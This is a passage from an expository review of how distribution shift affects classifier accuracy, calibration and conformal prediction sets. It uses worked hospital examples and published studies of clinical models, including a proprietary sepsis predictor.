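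Lin and colleagues infer that omitted variables are strong in the first data set and weak in the second. This is plausible because they used the writer's intention to separate the training sentences from the test sentences. But in the version of their method for regression and classification, ν grows with the size of the model's outputs, so the added term also works like ordinary regularization. They compared their models with doubly robust and unadjusted training but not with a model that only penalized large outputs, so some of the gain may be unrelated to omitted variables.

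### What a small labelled sample settles

The random sample of 100 labelled patients described earlier would also show how accurate the model is. At hospital Q in the emergency department example, the team would measure an accuracy of about 43% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, which rules out the 72% that importance weighting predicts. In the simpler testing example, 50 of the 100 patients would have a negative test. Two or three of those 50 would be sick under covariate shift and about 12 under label shift, so the team could nearly always tell which shift had occurred.

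Detecting smaller changes requires far more labels. To detect a 3-point change in a risk near 50% at two standard errors, the team needs about 1,100 labels for that kind of patient alone, and detecting a change half that size requires four times as many. Labels are also unsuitable if they come only from patients whom doctors chose to investigate, because those patients may be sicker than others with the same record.

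The team can also use the labels for training. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to choose the best mix of source and target error to minimize, given the two sample sizes, the difference between the settings and the complexity of the models. The error guarantee for this mix is never worse than the guarantee for using the target labels alone or for weighting both settings equally.

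Finally, with labels, the omitted-variable bound can be used to measure the strength of whatever the record leaves out. This strength is the gap between actual and estimated error divided by σν, which at Q would be 0.63 with a standard error of about 0.11. The value is specific to Q, and the same hidden variable would have a strength of 0.37 at another hospital where half of the patients lack a regular doctor.

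## What happens to the probabilities a classifier reports

A doctor who orders a test for every patient with a reported risk above 40% needs the risks to be accurate, not just ranked correctly. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that calibrating a classifier, estimating the prevalence and estimating the classifier's accuracy are equivalent problems in a new setting, so a perfect method for any one of them would solve the other two. Averaging calibrated risks gives the prevalence. Conversely, someone who could estimate the prevalence in any group could do so for all patients with a reported risk of 70% and check whether 70% of them are sick.

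The impossibility results in the previous section therefore also apply to calibration. Without further assumptions, unlabelled records can't show whether a reported probability of 70% is right at a new hospital.

### What each assumption promises

A classifier that reports the exact p(y|x) stays calibrated under covariate shift. Most classifiers are at best calibrated on average, because they give the same score to inputs with different risks. Suppose a model gives patients of types A and B a 50% risk, when their true risks are 30% and 70%. If the two types are equally common, half of these patients are sick and the score is calibrated. If type A makes up 80% of these patients in the target population, 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% of them are sick, although neither type's risk has changed.

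Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition under which covariate shift leaves calibration unchanged. For each score, the inputs that receive it must have the same average true risk in the source and the target. In their example, inputs follow a bell curve centred on −0.5 in the source and on 0.5 in the target, and both the score and the true risk depend only on the distance from zero. Moving the curve replaces some inputs with their mirror images, which have the same score and risk, so the condition holds. The condition guarantees only that calibration gets no worse. In this example, the classifier is miscalibrated in both settings, because inputs with a score of 75% have a true rate of 50%.

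Label shift allows a stronger guarantee. If p(x|y) stays the same, the distribution of the score within each class also stays the same, as does that of anything else computed from x. The label shift correction can therefore be applied to the score alone. In the example with types A and B, suppose the share of sick patients falls from 50% to 20% through a label shift. The correction changes the score of 50% to 20%, which is right on average, even though the risk is now about 10% for type A and about 37% for type B. The correction requires the right class frequencies and scores that were calibrated in the source.

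Neither guarantee holds under latent shift. In the emergency department example, the risks the source model predicts (60% after a visit and 12% otherwise) are exact at hospital P, so its expected calibration error (ECE) there is zero. The table gives the ECE at hospitals that differ from P only in how many patients lack a regular doctor. The last row is hospital Q.

| Share with no regular doctor | Source model | Label shift correction, BBSE estimate | Label shift correction, true prevalence |
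|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as at P) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.054 |
| 50% | 0.147 | 0.266 | 0.154 |
| 90% | 0.295 | 0.532 | 0.334 |

At Q, both versions of the correction make the error larger, while adjusting for U removes it.

Comparing averages could miss the problem. The source model's risks average 39% at Q, where 36% of the patients are sick. The model overstates the risk after a visit and understates it otherwise, and the two errors nearly cancel. With a single wide bin, the ECE would be only 0.025. Weighting P's labelled cases by their inputs also misses the error, predicting an ECE of zero at Q, because the model is exactly right for both inputs at P.

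### Recalibrating the scores

Temperature scaling assumes that the labelled cases used to choose the temperature resemble the target cases. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested this on photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other defects. Temperature scaling on clean images worked well for clean test images but much less well as the defects grew. Averaging the predictions of several networks helped more.

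If only the distribution of inputs changes, importance weights can correct the choice of temperature. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the calibration loss in the target equals the weighted calibration loss in the source, using the same identity that justifies weighted training. For example, if type A patients make up 50% of the source and 80% of the target, and type B patients make up the rest, the weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. If 30% of type A and 70% of type B are sick in both settings, the weighted share of sick patients in the source is 0.5 × 1.6 × 30% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 70% = 38%, which matches the target.

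Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, built a method on this idea. They start from a standard way of splitting the squared error of the reported probabilities:

E‖f(x) − y‖² = E‖f(x) − c(x)‖² + 1 − E‖c(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the list of reported class probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and c(x) is the list of observed class frequencies among cases with the same f(x). The first term on the right is the calibration error. The rest gets smaller as the classifier separates the cases better. The squared error is therefore never less than the calibration error, and reducing the squared error improves calibration, separation or both.

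The method has three steps:

1. Train an extra layer of the network to make source and target inputs hard to tell apart, so that no weight has to be very large.
2. Train a second classifier to tell source from target, and calculate the weights from its output.
3. Choose the temperature that minimizes the weighted squared error on held-out source cases.

The table shows the ECE on five of their shifts. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. DSLR and Amazon contain pictures of office objects, which were taken with a camera for DSLR and collected from the online shop for Amazon.

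| Source → target | Wrong predictions | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 47% | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST → USPS | 23% | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 34% | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 70% | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| DSLR → Amazon | 70% | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

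A picture of a 7 is a 7 in any collection, so shifts between digit datasets are plausible covariate shifts. But the datasets may overlap little. MNIST's handwritten digits look little like SVHN's house numbers, so when MNIST is the source and SVHN is the target, most of the weights are close to zero and the result depends on a few images. Weighting alone made calibration worse in this case, and the ECE had a standard deviation of 9 points across runs. The theoretical guarantee is also weak in such cases, because the error bound of Park and colleagues multiplies the error of the second classifier by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. For U = 6, that factor is 2,401.

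The last row shows that recalibrating on source data can make overconfidence worse. All of the calibration error there was overconfidence, so the figures imply that temperature scaling raised average confidence from 65% to 96%, while the classifier was right 30% of the time. This probably happened because the network made hardly any mistakes on the 74 held-out source pictures, so higher confidence looked justified.

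Dong and colleagues add a second output layer that estimates p(y|x) without using weights. They group source and target cases by the classifier's score. Training then penalizes any difference between the average estimated p(y|x) of the source cases and that of the target cases in the same group. They tested a small network, LeNet-5, on SVHN after training it on the other two digit collections. Its ECE was 61.9% without recalibration and 61.3% with temperature scaling. The new method reduced it to 21.5%, compared with 23.7% for a rival method that trains for the worst case and 1.0% for calibration with labels from the target.

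Their method still assumes covariate shift. It also needs good estimates of p(y|x) for the target inputs, and the layer that produces them learns only from source labels. If that layer makes the same mistakes on house numbers as the classifier, the two averages can agree while both are wrong. This may be why so much error remained.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes a method that needs no target data. The method filters fine detail out of the training images, on the theory that a change of setting mostly alters fine detail, and blocks training steps that would worsen calibration on the source data. The paper reports a 40% lower calibration error on Camelyon17, a collection of tumour slides from different hospitals. Filtering can help when the hospitals' scanners differ, but it doesn't address a change in the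 relationship between image and disease.

### Calibration in several environments at once

A developer with labels from several hospitals can require the model to be calibrated at every one of them. The blood reading example shows why this might help in a new hospital. The model there predicts severity as (1 − w)x₁ + wx₂, from the patient's exposure x₁ and a reading x₂ with error variance c. For a numerical label, calibration means that patients with the same prediction have that severity on average. If exposure follows a bell curve with variance v, then for each unit that the prediction rises, the average severity rises by

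(v + w) / (v + w²(1 + c)).

Calibration requires this to equal 1, which happens only if w = 0 or w = 1/(1 + c). With c = 1 in one hospital and c = 3 in another, the nonzero solutions are 1/2 and 1/4, so only w = 0 is calibrated in both. To be calibrated in every hospital, the model must therefore drop the unstable reading, as it must under invariant risk minimization.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proves results of this kind for many inputs. Its covariate shift result requires more environments than unstable inputs, and at least three more environments than stable inputs. A classifier using records with 100 stable inputs would need data from at least 103 hospitals. The environments must also differ enough from one another.

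With a hidden confounder, there may be no model whose probabilities are right in every setting. In the emergency department example, the risk after a visit differs between hospitals, so no single figure is right for all of them. Ignoring visits doesn't help, because the prevalence also differs. But the developer can discover this from the training hospitals' data before selling the model to another hospital.

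### Sets of labels instead of probabilities

Some methods report a set of possible labels that should contain the right one, say, 90% of the time. The usual technique is conformal prediction:

1. Run the classifier on held-out labelled cases and record, for each, one minus the probability it gave to the right label.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these numbers do not exceed.
3. For a new case, report every label whose number is at or below the threshold.

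If the new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones, the prediction sets include the right label at least about 90% of the time, even when the probabilities are badly calibrated. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues extended this guarantee to covariate shift by weighting the held-out cases by q(x)/p(x). Podkopaev and Ramdas extended it to label shift in 2021, using weights of q(y)/p(y). Both extensions require the correct weights, and their guarantees are only approximate when the weights are estimated.

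Skipping the weights can make a statistical guarantee fail far more often than it should. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) deals with designs that an algorithm selects because a model predicts they will perform well. It calculates a lower limit on each design's performance that should hold 90% of the time. The limit held only 42% of the time without weights and 99% with them, but the weighted method could certify only 17% of the designs.

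*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) simulated a related task, choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate below 40% when the new cases are harder than the held-out ones. With ten held-out cases, the weighted rule produced no threshold in 93% of trials, while one of two unweighted rules exceeded the limit in 28%. With 100 cases, both unweighted rules exceeded the limit in almost every trial, and the weighted rule did so in about 8%. The unweighted rules did worse with more data because their safety margin shrinks as the sample grows.

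Correct input weights don't protect against a hidden confounder. In the emergency department example, a rule set for 90% coverage at P gives both labels to patients with a visit and only "healthy" to the rest. These sets contain the right label for 91% of patients at P. Weighting P's data by input predicts 95% coverage at Q, but actual coverage is 81%, and only 57% among patients without a visit. With label shift weights, every patient gets both labels, so the sets always contain the right label but don't show which one it is.

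### Experiments with hidden variables

Few experiments directly measure calibration under a controlled shift in a hidden confounder. The experiments on latent shift described earlier mostly report accuracy, AUROC or squared error. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* varies the strength of the shift step by step but measures only squared error, which depends on both calibration and how well the model separates cases. The best exception is the simulation by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues in which adjustment removed most of the typical error in the predicted probabilities.

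*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) reports an experiment on ten data sets in which the feature that shifted was hidden from the classifier. For each data set, the researchers picked one feature, removed it from the inputs, then trained on cases from the lower half of its range and tested on cases from the upper half. Standard conformal sets, which were meant to include the right label in 90% of cases, included it in 66.7% of the test cases. The paper's own rule-based sets included it in 69.7%, but they were larger, averaging 1.36 labels compared with 1.03.

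The paper treats this as a covariate shift, but once the feature is hidden, p(y|x) can change too. If the feature influences both the label and the remaining inputs, it is a hidden confounder. The shift is harsher than a latent shift with overlap because the training data contain no cases from the upper half. The researchers didn't choose the features for being confounders, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost coverage is due to confounding.

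García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, study the problem directly, but for numerical outcomes. In the simplest version of their model, the expected outcome is

βx + K(x − average x),

where β is the causal effect of x and K captures the influence of the hidden confounder. Suppose that x averages 2 in the source and the best line there is 1 + 0.5x. The model has no separate constant term, so the 1 must come from −2K, which gives K = −0.5 and β = 1. If x averages 6 in the target, the right line there is x − 0.5(x − 6) = 3 + 0.5x. The source line is too low by 2 for everyone, and unlabelled target inputs are enough to correct it.

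This works only if the relation is linear and the confounder is linked to x in the same way in both settings. García Meixide and Ríos Insua report that their prediction intervals had close to the intended coverage in simulations with four sample sizes and three different numbers of inputs. The best coverage from ordinary regression was about as good as the worst from their intervals. It's encouraging that calibrated predictions are possible under hidden confounding, but a yes-or-no diagnosis doesn't fit this linear model.

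### Calibration in medical use

Medical studies often test ranking and calibration separately. To measure calibration, researchers fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log odds of the reported risk. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the reported risks are too extreme, and a positive intercept with a slope of 1 means they are too low.

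The calibration slope and intercept help distinguish the kinds of shift. Label shift multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. If the scores were calibrated in the source, the slope therefore stays at 1 and the intercept moves by the logarithm of that factor. But in the emergency department example, the slope falls from 1 at P to −0.2 at Q.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a 2026 study of intensive care in the Polish region of Silesia, calls a change in the intercept alone "level drift" and a change in the weights of the inputs "structural drift". After adjustment for other variables, 15 of 37 associations with death differed between the periods it compared, but these changes partly cancelled out. When the researchers tested a model on later patients, it ranked them by risk about as well as before, its calibration slopes stayed near 1, and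 mainly the intercept changed. Re-estimating the baseline risk alone would correct most of this kind of error.

Other models have also lost calibration in ways that monitoring the AUROC alone would barely detect. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later rounds of the same US survey. By 2024, the model's AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its ECE had risen from 0.007 to 0.035, and severe tooth loss was 21% less common than it predicted. In a different national survey, its AUROC was 0.868, but severe tooth loss was 35% more common than predicted.

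*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* tested a model that predicts long hospital stays after aortic repair. At a second hospital, the calibration slope was 0.86, not significantly different from 1, but the intercept rose from 0.005 to 1.633, which means the odds of a long stay were about five times as high as the model predicted. The paper suggests that differences in care, discharge policies or referrals may explain the change. A different discharge policy directly changes which patients are labelled as having a long stay, so the change in intercept doesn't prove that the patients within each class are the same as before.

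Ranking and calibration can also fail together. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts long intensive care stays after heart bypass surgery. When the model moved from one US database to another, its AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.645 and its calibration slope from 0.97 to 0.63. The average predicted risk was about 5% above the observed rate in both databases. Label shift can't explain these drops, because it would not have changed the AUROC or the slope. They could come from a hidden confounder, from covariate shift acting on an imperfect model, or from differences in how the data were recorded.

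Some models keep their calibration. *Developing prediction models for electrolyte abnormalities in patients indicated for antihypertensive therapy* tested two models on records from British general practices. After one year, high potassium was 4% more common than predicted and low sodium 14% less common. Calibration varied more among the smaller practices.

A classifier can rank patients usefully without reporting usable probabilities. One example is a widely used sepsis model that the US software company Epic builds into its hospital record system. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study of 27,697 patients, found that the first version performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091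 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. They compared the health systems at the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
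| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The scores run from 0 to 100. If they were calibrated percentages, at least 37% of Emory patients with a score of 37 or more would develop sepsis, but only 25% did. The sepsis rate was below the threshold in all four systems. The differences between thresholds are harder to interpret. Under pure label shift, a fixed model would catch 60% of cases at the same score everywhere, but each system used a differently tuned version.

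In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) changed only the definition of sepsis, keeping the patients and scores the same. They used 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group that had trained the model's second version on its own data.

| Definition of sepsis | Share of encounters | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
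| Quality reporting (SEP-1) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Clinical research (Sepsis-3) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Public health surveillance (ASE) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The model ranks encounters best under the definition for which its calibration is worst. In each row, the ECE and the share of encounters add up to about 8%, as expected if the scores averaged 8% and were too high throughout. The ECE is larger for definitions under which sepsis is rarer. A model that reported zero risk for everyone would have a lower ECE on all three definitions, so an ECE of 0.05 is not small here.

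Results also depend on the period that a score refers to. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned second version in another Boston-area group. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of the patients with a score of 25 or more developed sepsis. The AUROC was only 0.62, and the corresponding share 4%, when they measured how well each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours.

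Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both note that the score isn't meant as an absolute probability. A doctor who read a score of 60 as a 60% risk would be badly misled. Hospitals can still use the score to decide whom to examine first, if they set their own threshold.

For many medical models, nobody can tell how far off the probabilities are. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, a 2026 review of models that predict heart disease and stroke, found that studies commonly left out calibration, whether or not they reported that the model ranked patients well. Doctors decide on preventive treatment by comparing a patient's risk with a threshold, so the decision depends on calibration.
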